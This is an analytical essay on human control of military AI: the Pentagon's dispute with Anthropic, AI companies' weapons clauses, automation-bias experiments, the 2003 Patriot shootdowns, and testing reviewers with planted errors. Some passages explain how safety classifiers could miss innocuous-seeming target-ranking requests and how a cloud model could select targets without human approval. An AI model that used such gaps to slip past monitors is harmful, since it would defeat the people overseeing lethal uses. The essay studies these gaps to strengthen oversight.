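The first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. In March the district court in California temporarily blocked the designation under this law, and on 27 August it set the designation aside. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet the law's definition. The Pentagon had relied partly on a question that an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

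The second law, from 2018, has a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the definition requires no bad motive and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic couldn't switch Claude off remotely, but it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever.

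Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" more narrowly because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that the word did not cover a contractor who openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

The September decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar Anthropic's products from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,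 2026). The litigation concerns the government's power over its suppliers, so it won't settle how much human control a weapon needs.

### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI has published the part of its contract with the Pentagon that deals with weapons. It lets the Pentagon use the AI "for all lawful purposes", with an exception that depends entirely on other rules. The AI may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" if a law, a regulation or the Pentagon's own policy "requires human control".

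The clause's next sentence cites Directive 3000.09, which requires room for human judgment rather than human control and lets senior officials approve autonomous weapons. If they approved one, the Pentagon's lawyers could argue that no policy requires human control over it. On that reading, the prohibition would not apply to the kind of weapon most people would expect it to cover.

OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the directive's limits on time and area amount to a requirement of human control. This argument is reasonable, but it would still allow a weapon to hunt for targets by itself for six hours within a large area, so OpenAI would gain little even if it won.

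The words "independently direct" narrow the prohibition further. If a model ranks 200 vehicles as targets and an officer approves the top 50 without looking at them, the model has arguably not directed anything independently, because the clause sets no standard for the officer's approval.

The clause also bars the AI from taking over other "high-stakes decisions" that require a person's approval under the same laws and policies. It therefore requires a human in the loop only where those rules already do. This requirement is most substantial for nuclear weapons, where Congress has endorsed the principle of positive human action. The directive has no general rule that a person must approve each target in an ordinary air strike.

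The clause has some value because a Pentagon official who broke one of these rules would also breach the contract, which OpenAI says it could then terminate. The clause could also become much stronger, without rewording, if Congress passed the Senate committee's draft defence bill, which would require human supervision of autonomous weapons and a way to stop them. The prohibition would then have a legal requirement for human control to apply to.

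Within days of the announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, approached Michael to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The additions OpenAI published on 2 March tightened the terms on domestic surveillance but did not change the sentence on weapons.

### Whether a contract can freeze the law

If the prohibition depends on Pentagon policy, it matters which version of the policy applies. OpenAI maintains that its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", and that the Pentagon must therefore follow those standards even if it later relaxes them. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, wrote that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law when the contract was signed.

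Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the contract's published wording doesn't fix the law at a certain date. "Lawful" and "applicable law" ordinarily refer to the law in force when someone acts. The contract gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, but only in a sentence about testing, which they read as a description of the directive and not as a promise to follow that version. Companies that want to fix the law at a certain date can use a freezing or stabilisation clause. The published text doesn't include one, although the unpublished parts might.

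Howard and Versweyveld also rely on precedent. In 1871 a railroad settled the Mottleys' injury claim by giving the couple free travel for life. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Supreme Court held in 1911 that the couple could no longer enforce the agreement. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court read contracts requiring savings banks to comply with "all applicable" statutes and regulations as including ones adopted later.

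The point about the wording is stronger than the one about the Mottleys, who wanted the railroad to do something that had become illegal. If the Pentagon relaxed its directive, it could still lawfully apply the old standard to OpenAI's models, so it could presumably promise to do so. A contract can't stop Congress from changing the law, but it can forbid a customer to do something lawful, as Anthropic's terms did. OpenAI could have written out the standard it wanted. Instead it referred to the Pentagon's rules, and the Pentagon "can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants", as Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI put it.

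Mulligan's statement would carry more weight if the Pentagon had said the same, since courts consider what both parties meant. The question may soon matter, because the White House ordered a revision of the directive in June. Even if OpenAI is right, freezing the 2023 directive would protect against weaker rules but would not add the missing requirement of human control.

### "Human responsibility for the use of force"

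When Altman announced the agreement, he said it reflected OpenAI's principles, including "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). This phrase concerns who is accountable for an attack, so an army could satisfy it by holding a colonel accountable for a weapon that chooses its own targets. The words "including for autonomous weapon systems" suggest that the principle allows such weapons.

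OpenAI's announcement also lists a "red line" against using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Unlike the published clause, the red line applies regardless of what other rules require. It would also forbid using OpenAI's models to direct such a weapon even if a colonel accepted full responsibility, which Altman's phrase would not. The published clause doesn't mention responsibility.

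The clause requires human control, or a human in the loop, only where another rule already requires it. It does not contain the ban a reader would expect from the red line alone, or the accountability they would expect from Altman's phrase alone.

### Google, xAI and the May agreements

Google signed its agreement for classified work in April 2026. The company has not published the text, but the news site The Information reported some of it. According to The Jerusalem Post, the parties agree that the AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons, "including target selection", without "appropriate human oversight and control".

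The reported wording is broader than OpenAI's in that it mentions target selection and doesn't depend on another rule. But it may not be binding. According to The Decoder, such language signals that a use would be unwelcome but doesn't make it a breach of contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, says "appropriate human oversight" doesn't necessarily put a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire.

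Other reported terms also favour the government. Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own. A Google spokesperson told Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) that AI should not be used for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight", omitting the word "control".

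Much less is known about the other suppliers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has a classified contract, but the text of its weapons terms does not appear to be public. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* describes the language of the various deals as similar. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with eight companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Reflection, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The weapons terms for these four also seem to be unpublished.

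| Company and document | Wording on weapons | Status | What it requires of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, terms for the Pentagon | No "lethal autonomous warfare" | Described in a court ruling | Some human role, which the phrase doesn't specify |
| OpenAI, Altman's announcement | "human responsibility for the use of force" | Public statement | Responsibility |
| OpenAI, red line | No use "to direct autonomous weapons systems" | Public statement | Some human role, which the phrase doesn't specify |
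| OpenAI, contract | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where a rule "requires human control" | Published excerpt | Control, or approval in the loop, if another rule requires it |
| Google, spokesperson | No autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight" | Public statement | Supervision, possibly only on the loop |
| Google, contract | "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control" | Reported only | Control, perhaps without legal force |
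| xAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Reflection | None found | Unpublished | Unknown |

None of these phrases includes the directive's term, "human judgment". No public wording requires an officer to weigh the facts of each strike that a company's model proposes.

### What a supplier can check

OpenAI has told its critics that the contract is only one of several safeguards. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software, and has staff with security clearances working with the Pentagon. It says these measures let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

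Cloud-only access rules out some weapons, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't consult a model in a data centre. OpenAI says that fully autonomous weapons would require "edge deployment", meaning that the model runs on the device itself, but a drone could also attack autonomously using a model in the cloud. It could send a picture of a road to the model, which picks out a truck and replies ten seconds later. At 60 kilometres an hour, the truck has moved about 170 metres by then, but a simple program on the drone can keep following it. The large model has selected the target and the small program guides the drone, without any person approving the attack. Cloud-only access doesn't prevent this design, although the risk of an enemy jamming the link makes it less attractive to an army.

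The safety software includes classifiers, small models that monitor the main one and can block some of its actions, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*. A classifier could probably catch an explicit request to attack people without approval. It would have more trouble with a request to rank 50 vehicles by how likely they are to be missile launchers. That request looks the same whether an analyst then spends an hour checking the answer or a program forwards the top ten to armed drones.

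OpenAI also describes its cleared engineers and safety researchers as "in the loop". It says they will help the government and improve the systems over time, but it doesn't say that a strike needs their approval. Requiring their approval would give OpenAI the kind of role in operations that the Pentagon accused Anthropic of seeking.

A supplier may be able to see little of how the military uses its model, as Anthropic's case shows. The district court found that Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. A monitoring tool gave the prompts risk scores, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. Anthropic's restrictions on use existed only in the contract. Biddle reports that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the US military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike on the Iranian girls' school, he said he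 did not know.

OpenAI may well see more, but outsiders can't confirm it. The Intercept sued for the contracts and received a version of OpenAI's, dated 27 February, in which the government had redacted all of a section called "System Oversight". The released papers from Google and xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks, so its absence isn't strong evidence of weaker oversight.

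The same lawsuit produced a document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed contract, but later said it was not the final version. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft and agreed to remove it. The public can't read the contract to see what replaced it.

A supplier that detected a forbidden use would still have to act on it. OpenAI could end the contract or update its classifiers to block the use. But under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law, a company can be a supply chain risk if it may manipulate its product to deny the government a function, even with good intentions. Blocking a use that the Pentagon considers lawful might fit that description. OpenAI could reply that the Pentagon had agreed to let it control its safety software, which puts it in a better position than Anthropic. Even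 so, Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

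## How well people catch a machine's errors

If a supplier can't see how an army uses its model, the officer who approves the model's recommendations may be the only person who can catch a mistake. Researchers have tested how well people catch such mistakes, mostly by studying doctors and recruiters, and more recently soldiers.

A reviewer can err by accepting bad advice, as happens with automation bias, or by rejecting good advice, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. In his criticism of oversight rules, Ben Green assumes that people make both errors. The experiments mostly support this assumption, but their results differ on which error is more common.

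### Better than people alone, but not better than the machine

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, conventionally a medium-sized effect. In the 171 results that also covered AI working alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations. Their earlier paper, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found this pattern in 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI.

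Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor diagnoses 75% of cases correctly, a program 90%, and the doctor using the program 85%. The doctor does better with the program's help but still worse than the program alone, because the doctor overrules correct diagnoses more often than they fix wrong ones. A hospital that required the doctor's approval as a safeguard would have more misdiagnoses than one that relied on the program alone.

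These averages don't reflect how serious each error is. A reviewer who wrongly rejects five valid targets but stops one strike on a hospital may be well worth having. The experiments also varied widely, and many used tasks very different from approving a recommendation.

Combinations of a person and an AI did better when the two handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation, but it makes sense. An officer can get information the software lacks by phoning someone near the target, but probably not by looking at the same image again.

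### Doctors who follow bad advice

In summer 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half got ordinary ChatGPT advice, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% with the ordinary advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, the doctors lost about 28 points on each case with flawed advice.

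About 70% of the participants chose to consult the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not that it is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did make that comparison. Wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were without help.

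Doctors can also gain a lot from advice that is sometimes wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians from 21 countries to answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

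In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of these. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians who already found the AI's answer plausible may have judged its citations more generously.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from following a machine's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. The radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, each with a suggested rating from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.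 For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

### Soldiers and doctors who turn down good advice

Experiments with military personnel suggest the opposite. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

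In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. The first two figures understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they also count trials in which the advice was right. When the advice is wrong, the study's statistical model predicts that cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

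The cadets may have resisted bad advice because of their training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but they were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft compared with 52% for the public. The statistical model adjusts for this difference, but not for every other difference between cadets and civilians. People who kept a wrong answer may also have been confident in their own identification without particularly distrusting AI.

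*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closer to real targeting. Its two experiments tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a replica of an AI system the military uses to choose targets. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the personnel showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, rather than the automation bias that many people fear.

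This is reassuring if soldiers reject recommendations to strike, but less so if they reject warnings not to strike. Kahn and colleagues give the USS *Vincennes* as an example. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

Doctors also fail to use good advice from AI. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave 101 American physicians six cases each, two with conventional resources only, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved the physicians' treatment plans, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. They exchanged fewer than two messages per case with the chatbot on average, and often omitted appropriate steps it had suggested. Adding everything it suggested to their own plans would have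 produced higher scores than either they or the chatbot achieved.

These experiments probably disagree partly because the advice was easier to check in some than in others. The cadets could compare an aircraft's wings and tail with a chart, whereas a radiologist has no such chart for a mammogram. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify. If so, a reviewer deciding whether a house contains a militant may behave more like the radiologists than the cadets.

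### Overseeing a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminates. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. In each of 12 rounds, they chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, and they earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. One group had no AI, another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the third had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

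Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared among those using the fair AI, while those using the generic AI discriminated against women. The researchers had told the generic AI group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how much each applicant gained or lost because of their gender.

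But the participants didn't follow either AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant much higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, though the bias in the advice still affected the participants' choices.

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports on a University of Washington hiring experiment in which people's choices did mirror an AI's racial bias. The two experiments differ in how closely people followed the advice, but human review did not filter out the discrimination in either one.

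This is a problem for the EU AI Act, which relies on overseers who understand a system's limits and can override it. Participants in the European experiment knew about the bias and were free to reject every recommendation. In interviews, some said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving them that guidance and monitoring the outcomes of their decisions.

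### Rare errors, workload and time

A machine that performs consistently can make its reviewers less watchful. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people watch an automated monitor in a simulated cockpit while steering and managing fuel. They caught about four in five of its failures when its reliability varied, but about a third when its reliability was constant. When watching the monitor was their only task, they did well either way. A later review that Kahn and colleagues cite also found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied.

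A more accurate machine can still be safer overall, even if reviewers become worse at catching its errors. In the invented targeting cell, 40 of the 400 nominations a day were wrong. If reviewers catch half of these, 20 wrong strikes remain. Suppose a better program makes only four errors a day, and the reviewers, who now rarely see one, catch a quarter of them. Three wrong strikes remain.

Pressure also makes people rely more on advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the aircraft task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. In the harder rounds, which varied the time limit and hid more of the aircraft, people were about three percentage points more likely to change their answer after receiving advice. The experiment can't separate the effect of the time limit from the effect of hiding more of the aircraft.

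The cadets had even less time than the 20 seconds that one Israeli officer reported for Lavender, though Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such brief checks were probably wrong. The Pakistani doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and still accepted many planted errors.

### Training, explanations and deciding first

People who know a little about AI may be worse at catching its errors than people who know nothing about it. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% for people with a modest background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Switching wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right, but the pattern suggests that a short introductory course could increase reliance on AI. The trial in Pakistan doesn't show whether its 20-hour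 course helped, because every participant had taken it.

Studies seem to disagree about how much explanations help. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations, and in the Israeli experiments explanations reduced algorithm aversion. But *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove that harm.

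These results are consistent if explanations mostly make people more willing to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. In the dermatology experiment, a citation that seemed supportive went with a rise in acceptance from 34% to 77% when the AI was right and the physician wrong, and with the sharp drop in resistance when the AI was wrong. Explanations of this kind therefore help most when the AI is usually right, and do little for a reviewer whose main purpose is to catch its mistakes.

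Reviewers who must decide before they see the machine's advice have their own answer to compare with it, but it isn't clear how much this helps. *AI Consilium* also summarises a 2026 trial in which clinicians improved both when the AI gave the first opinion and when it gave the second. The cadets and dermatologists all answered first, and the dermatologists still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the AI wrongly contradicted them. Deciding first also means doing the whole job, so an army that required it would lose much of the time the software was supposed to save.

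### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system whose software classifies the objects its radar detects and advises the crew on what to shoot at. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. Its transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had failed. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database on the Royal Air Force inquiry, a power failure had also disabled the warning light, so the two airmen didn't know the transponder wasn't working. They began a rapid descent from 23,000 feet when they were about 16 miles, or one minute's flying time, from a Patriot battery.

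A Patriot battery's screen showed a Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the crew. They checked for a friendly signal, received none, and fired. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and acted in "perceived self-defense". The British inquiry noted that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

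Two days later, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot attacked the battery's radar, according to SpaceNews. On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. A military investigation blamed operators at two batteries, who had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a December 2004 article in the AI Incident Database.

Patriots also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. Two of the 11 engagements were therefore against friendly aircraft, an 18% rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign. Even if the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and almost a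 third of its warnings would have been wrong.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defense secretary, criticised the identification equipment, the poor data sharing between units, and the Patriot's largely automatic operation. The Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, in which a slow response would be fatal. The board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control. It still considered the Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success", and said the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

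CNAS (2017) attributes these deaths to a mix of human and machine failures, and automation bias alone doesn't explain them. The Tornado's transponder was broken, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide and little evidence against the machine's classification. The soldiers were in the loop, but to make much difference they would have needed a better picture of the airspace or permission to wait.

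### From the laboratory to war and medicine

These experiments planted errors much more often than a good working system would make them. Half the cases in the flawed arm of the Pakistani trial contained an error, as did almost a quarter of the mammograms. Real reviewers may see an error once a week and be less alert to it. None of the experiments with doctors, cadets or recruiters involved 1,200 decisions in a shift, and the recruiters and bankers made only 12.

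Other differences could make real reviewers more careful. Soldiers and doctors know that a mistake may kill someone, and they can often consult colleagues or ask for more information. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a real-world trial of a chatbot that helped prepare patients' visits to specialists. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's reports from those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence that doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious error.

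Most of the experiments also tested whether people accept false information, not whether they notice missing information. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, omissions made up more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors. A doctor reading a sensible list of treatments may not notice that it leaves out a blood test. An officer may correctly confirm that a building on the screen is a warehouse without learning that the one next door is a clinic.

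Short experiments can't measure how reviewers change over years. Medical Economics reports evidence that endoscopists lost skill after working with AI during colonoscopies. A doctor who rarely diagnoses anything unaided may eventually be unable to tell when the machine is wrong.

Organisations also influence their reviewers in ways that a test of individuals would miss. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* uses the Patriot missile system as a case in which an army's policies and procedures produced automation bias. An officer who would question a machine's advice in an experiment may accept it on duty if official procedure is to trust it.

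## How each requirement can be tested

Official procedure can change how people treat a machine's advice, so a convincing test of human judgment has to involve the people who do the job, with their usual screens, workload and orders. It is easier to test whether a weapon fires without an approval, which an engineer can do in an afternoon. Responsibility is harder to test because people may not know who will be held responsible for a wrong strike until one happens.

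### Strikes without an approval

A system fails the requirement for a human in the loop if its action takes effect before a person acts. Testers can check for this before the system enters service by trying to make it act alone. With a weapon, for example, they can send it a target and approve nothing, cut the radio link, or log the operator out halfway through, and the design fails if the weapon still fires.

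Once the system is in use, auditors can check its logs. Each strike needs an approval time-stamped before it, and the approval must not cover more than the rule allows. If the invented targeting cell carried out 362 strikes in a day but logged only 350 approvals, either some strikes had no approval or some approvals covered several targets. Auditors should also look for approvals logged while the officer was on leave, which may mean someone shared a password, and approvals at exact two-second intervals, which may mean a script is clicking "approve".

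The EU's AI Act requires the logs of remote biometric identification systems to identify the people who verified each match. Organisations that use high-risk systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months, so a log may already have been deleted if someone complains a year after a wrong match.

Time stamps can prove that a reviewer decided too quickly to have exercised judgment, but a longer review doesn't prove that they did. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds can't have read them. An officer who takes ten minutes over a target may have studied it or been doing something else.

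### Three groups of reviewers

The approval rate is no better as evidence of judgment. The targeting cell's software nominates 400 targets a day, of which 40 are wrong. Suppose careful reviewers reject half of the wrong targets and 5% of the right ones. They reject 20 + 18 = 38 nominations and approve the other 362, or 90.5%, including 20 wrong targets. Reviewers who reject 38 nominations at random have the same approval rate, but on average they catch only about four wrong targets and approve about 36.

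Signal detection theory separates how well a reviewer can distinguish wrong targets from right ones and how readily the reviewer rejects nominations. In the theory, every nomination raises some doubt in the reviewer's mind. Wrong targets raise more doubt on average, but some right targets raise more doubt than some wrong ones. The reviewer rejects a nomination when the doubt passes a threshold called the criterion. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"), is the difference between the average doubt for wrong targets and for right ones, measured in standard deviations.

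To calculate d′, a tester needs the share of wrong targets that reviewers reject (the hit rate) and the share of right targets that they reject (the false-alarm rate):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. The careful reviewers' d′ is 0 − (−1.64), or about 1.6. The random reviewers reject 9.5% of both kinds of target, so their d′ is zero.

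Suspicious reviewers can have the same sensitivity as careful ones but need less doubt to reject a target. If their sensitivity (d′) is 1.6 and they reject 80% of the wrong targets, they also reject about 21% of the right ones.

| | Careful | Random | Suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets rejected, out of 40 | 20 | About 4 | 32 |
| Right targets rejected, out of 360 | 18 | About 34 | About 76 |
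| Approval rate | 90.5% | 90.5% | 73% |
| Wrong strikes | 20 | About 36 | 8 |
| Correct decisions | 90.5% | 82% | 79% |
| d′ | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |

Accuracy is also misleading. Because nine in ten nominations are right, someone who approves everything makes the correct decision 90% of the time, almost as often as the careful reviewers. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), a study of people working with AI, reports a similar problem. Participants were about equally accurate with different software designs, but designs that recommended an answer led them to require less evidence. Expertise didn't prevent this.

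Suspicious reviewers prevent 12 more wrong strikes a day than careful ones, but they also give up 58 more valid targets. The table doesn't show which kind of reviewer is better. A commander has to judge whether preventing those strikes is worth losing those targets.

### Planting errors

An army can't normally calculate its reviewers' hit rate, because it doesn't know which nominations are wrong. It can make the calculation possible by planting known errors.

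Suppose testers add 20 false nominations, such as a clinic labelled "warehouse", and make them about as hard to spot as real errors. The careful reviewers will catch about ten and the random reviewers about two. If the pass mark is six catches, luck will make careful reviewers fail only about 2% of the time and random reviewers pass only about 1% of the time.

Counting the planted errors a reviewer catches isn't enough, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches all 20. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five AI models checked restaurant recommendations, some with planted errors. The models caught at least 99% of the errors on average, but one of them also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations, and 96% when each recommendation came with a long account of the checks supposedly behind it. These reviewers were software, but a test that counted only caught errors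 would also pass a person who rejected correct decisions this often.

The targeting cell can guard against this by looking at the ordinary nominations too. The careful reviewers rejected 38 of them. Even if all 38 were valid targets, the reviewers' false-alarm rate would be 38 out of 360, or 10.6%, and their d′ would be at least 1.25. The testers therefore don't need to know which ordinary nominations were wrong to show that these reviewers exercise some judgment.

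Two recent proposals for overseeing AI that writes software use planted errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) would measure how many of these errors a reviewer catches unaided, and whether that number falls over time. It would also compare the usual review time with the time available, and count how often reviewers record their own view before they see the machine's output. Another indicator compares how often a reviewer overrides the machine with how often the machine is wrong. This would expose a reviewer who never overrides, but the random reviewers would look almost perfect, because they override 9.5% of nominations from a machine that is wrong 10% of the time.

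*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) is about the companies' own research, where less than 0.01% of what AI agents do reaches dedicated human safety review. It proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. According to the paper, nobody has yet published such a test of the human reviewers.

### False bombs in airport luggage

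Airports have planted errors in live work for decades through threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if they suspect a threat, and the system immediately tells them whether the threat was planted. If it was, they look at the bag again without the added image. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors, before airport screening began.

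False threat images usually appear in 1% to 4% of bags. They let managers score each screener. They also show screeners apparent threats more often, which helps because people tend to overlook things they rarely see. The EU requires extra training for screeners whose score falls below a threshold.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined four years of results from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and 1.2 million false images. They compared screeners' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of these items. Those who scored higher on the false images were more likely to find the real items, with the odds rising by almost 50% for each standard deviation in score.

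But it takes many images to judge one person. Buser and colleagues calculated reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from ability rather than luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a rough comparison. A decision with consequences for a screener, such as compulsory retraining, calls for at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. By the same formula, 20 images give a reliability of only about 0.3. So with 20 planted errors, the commander can separate careful reviewers from random ones but can't tell which of three fairly careful reviewers is best.

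The airport's scores also rose over the four years, and by the end many screeners were close to the maximum. They may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the images, but the data couldn't show which. Screeners at one airport thought that about a third of the false images looked artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, used a simulated screening task to study how this affects detection. Reviewers seem better than they are when planted errors look planted, and screeners did catch more false images than real items in covert tests.

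The airport's system had no usable data on false alarms, so Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate d′. Airports could collect this data by also inserting stored images of harmless bags and counting how often screeners reject them.

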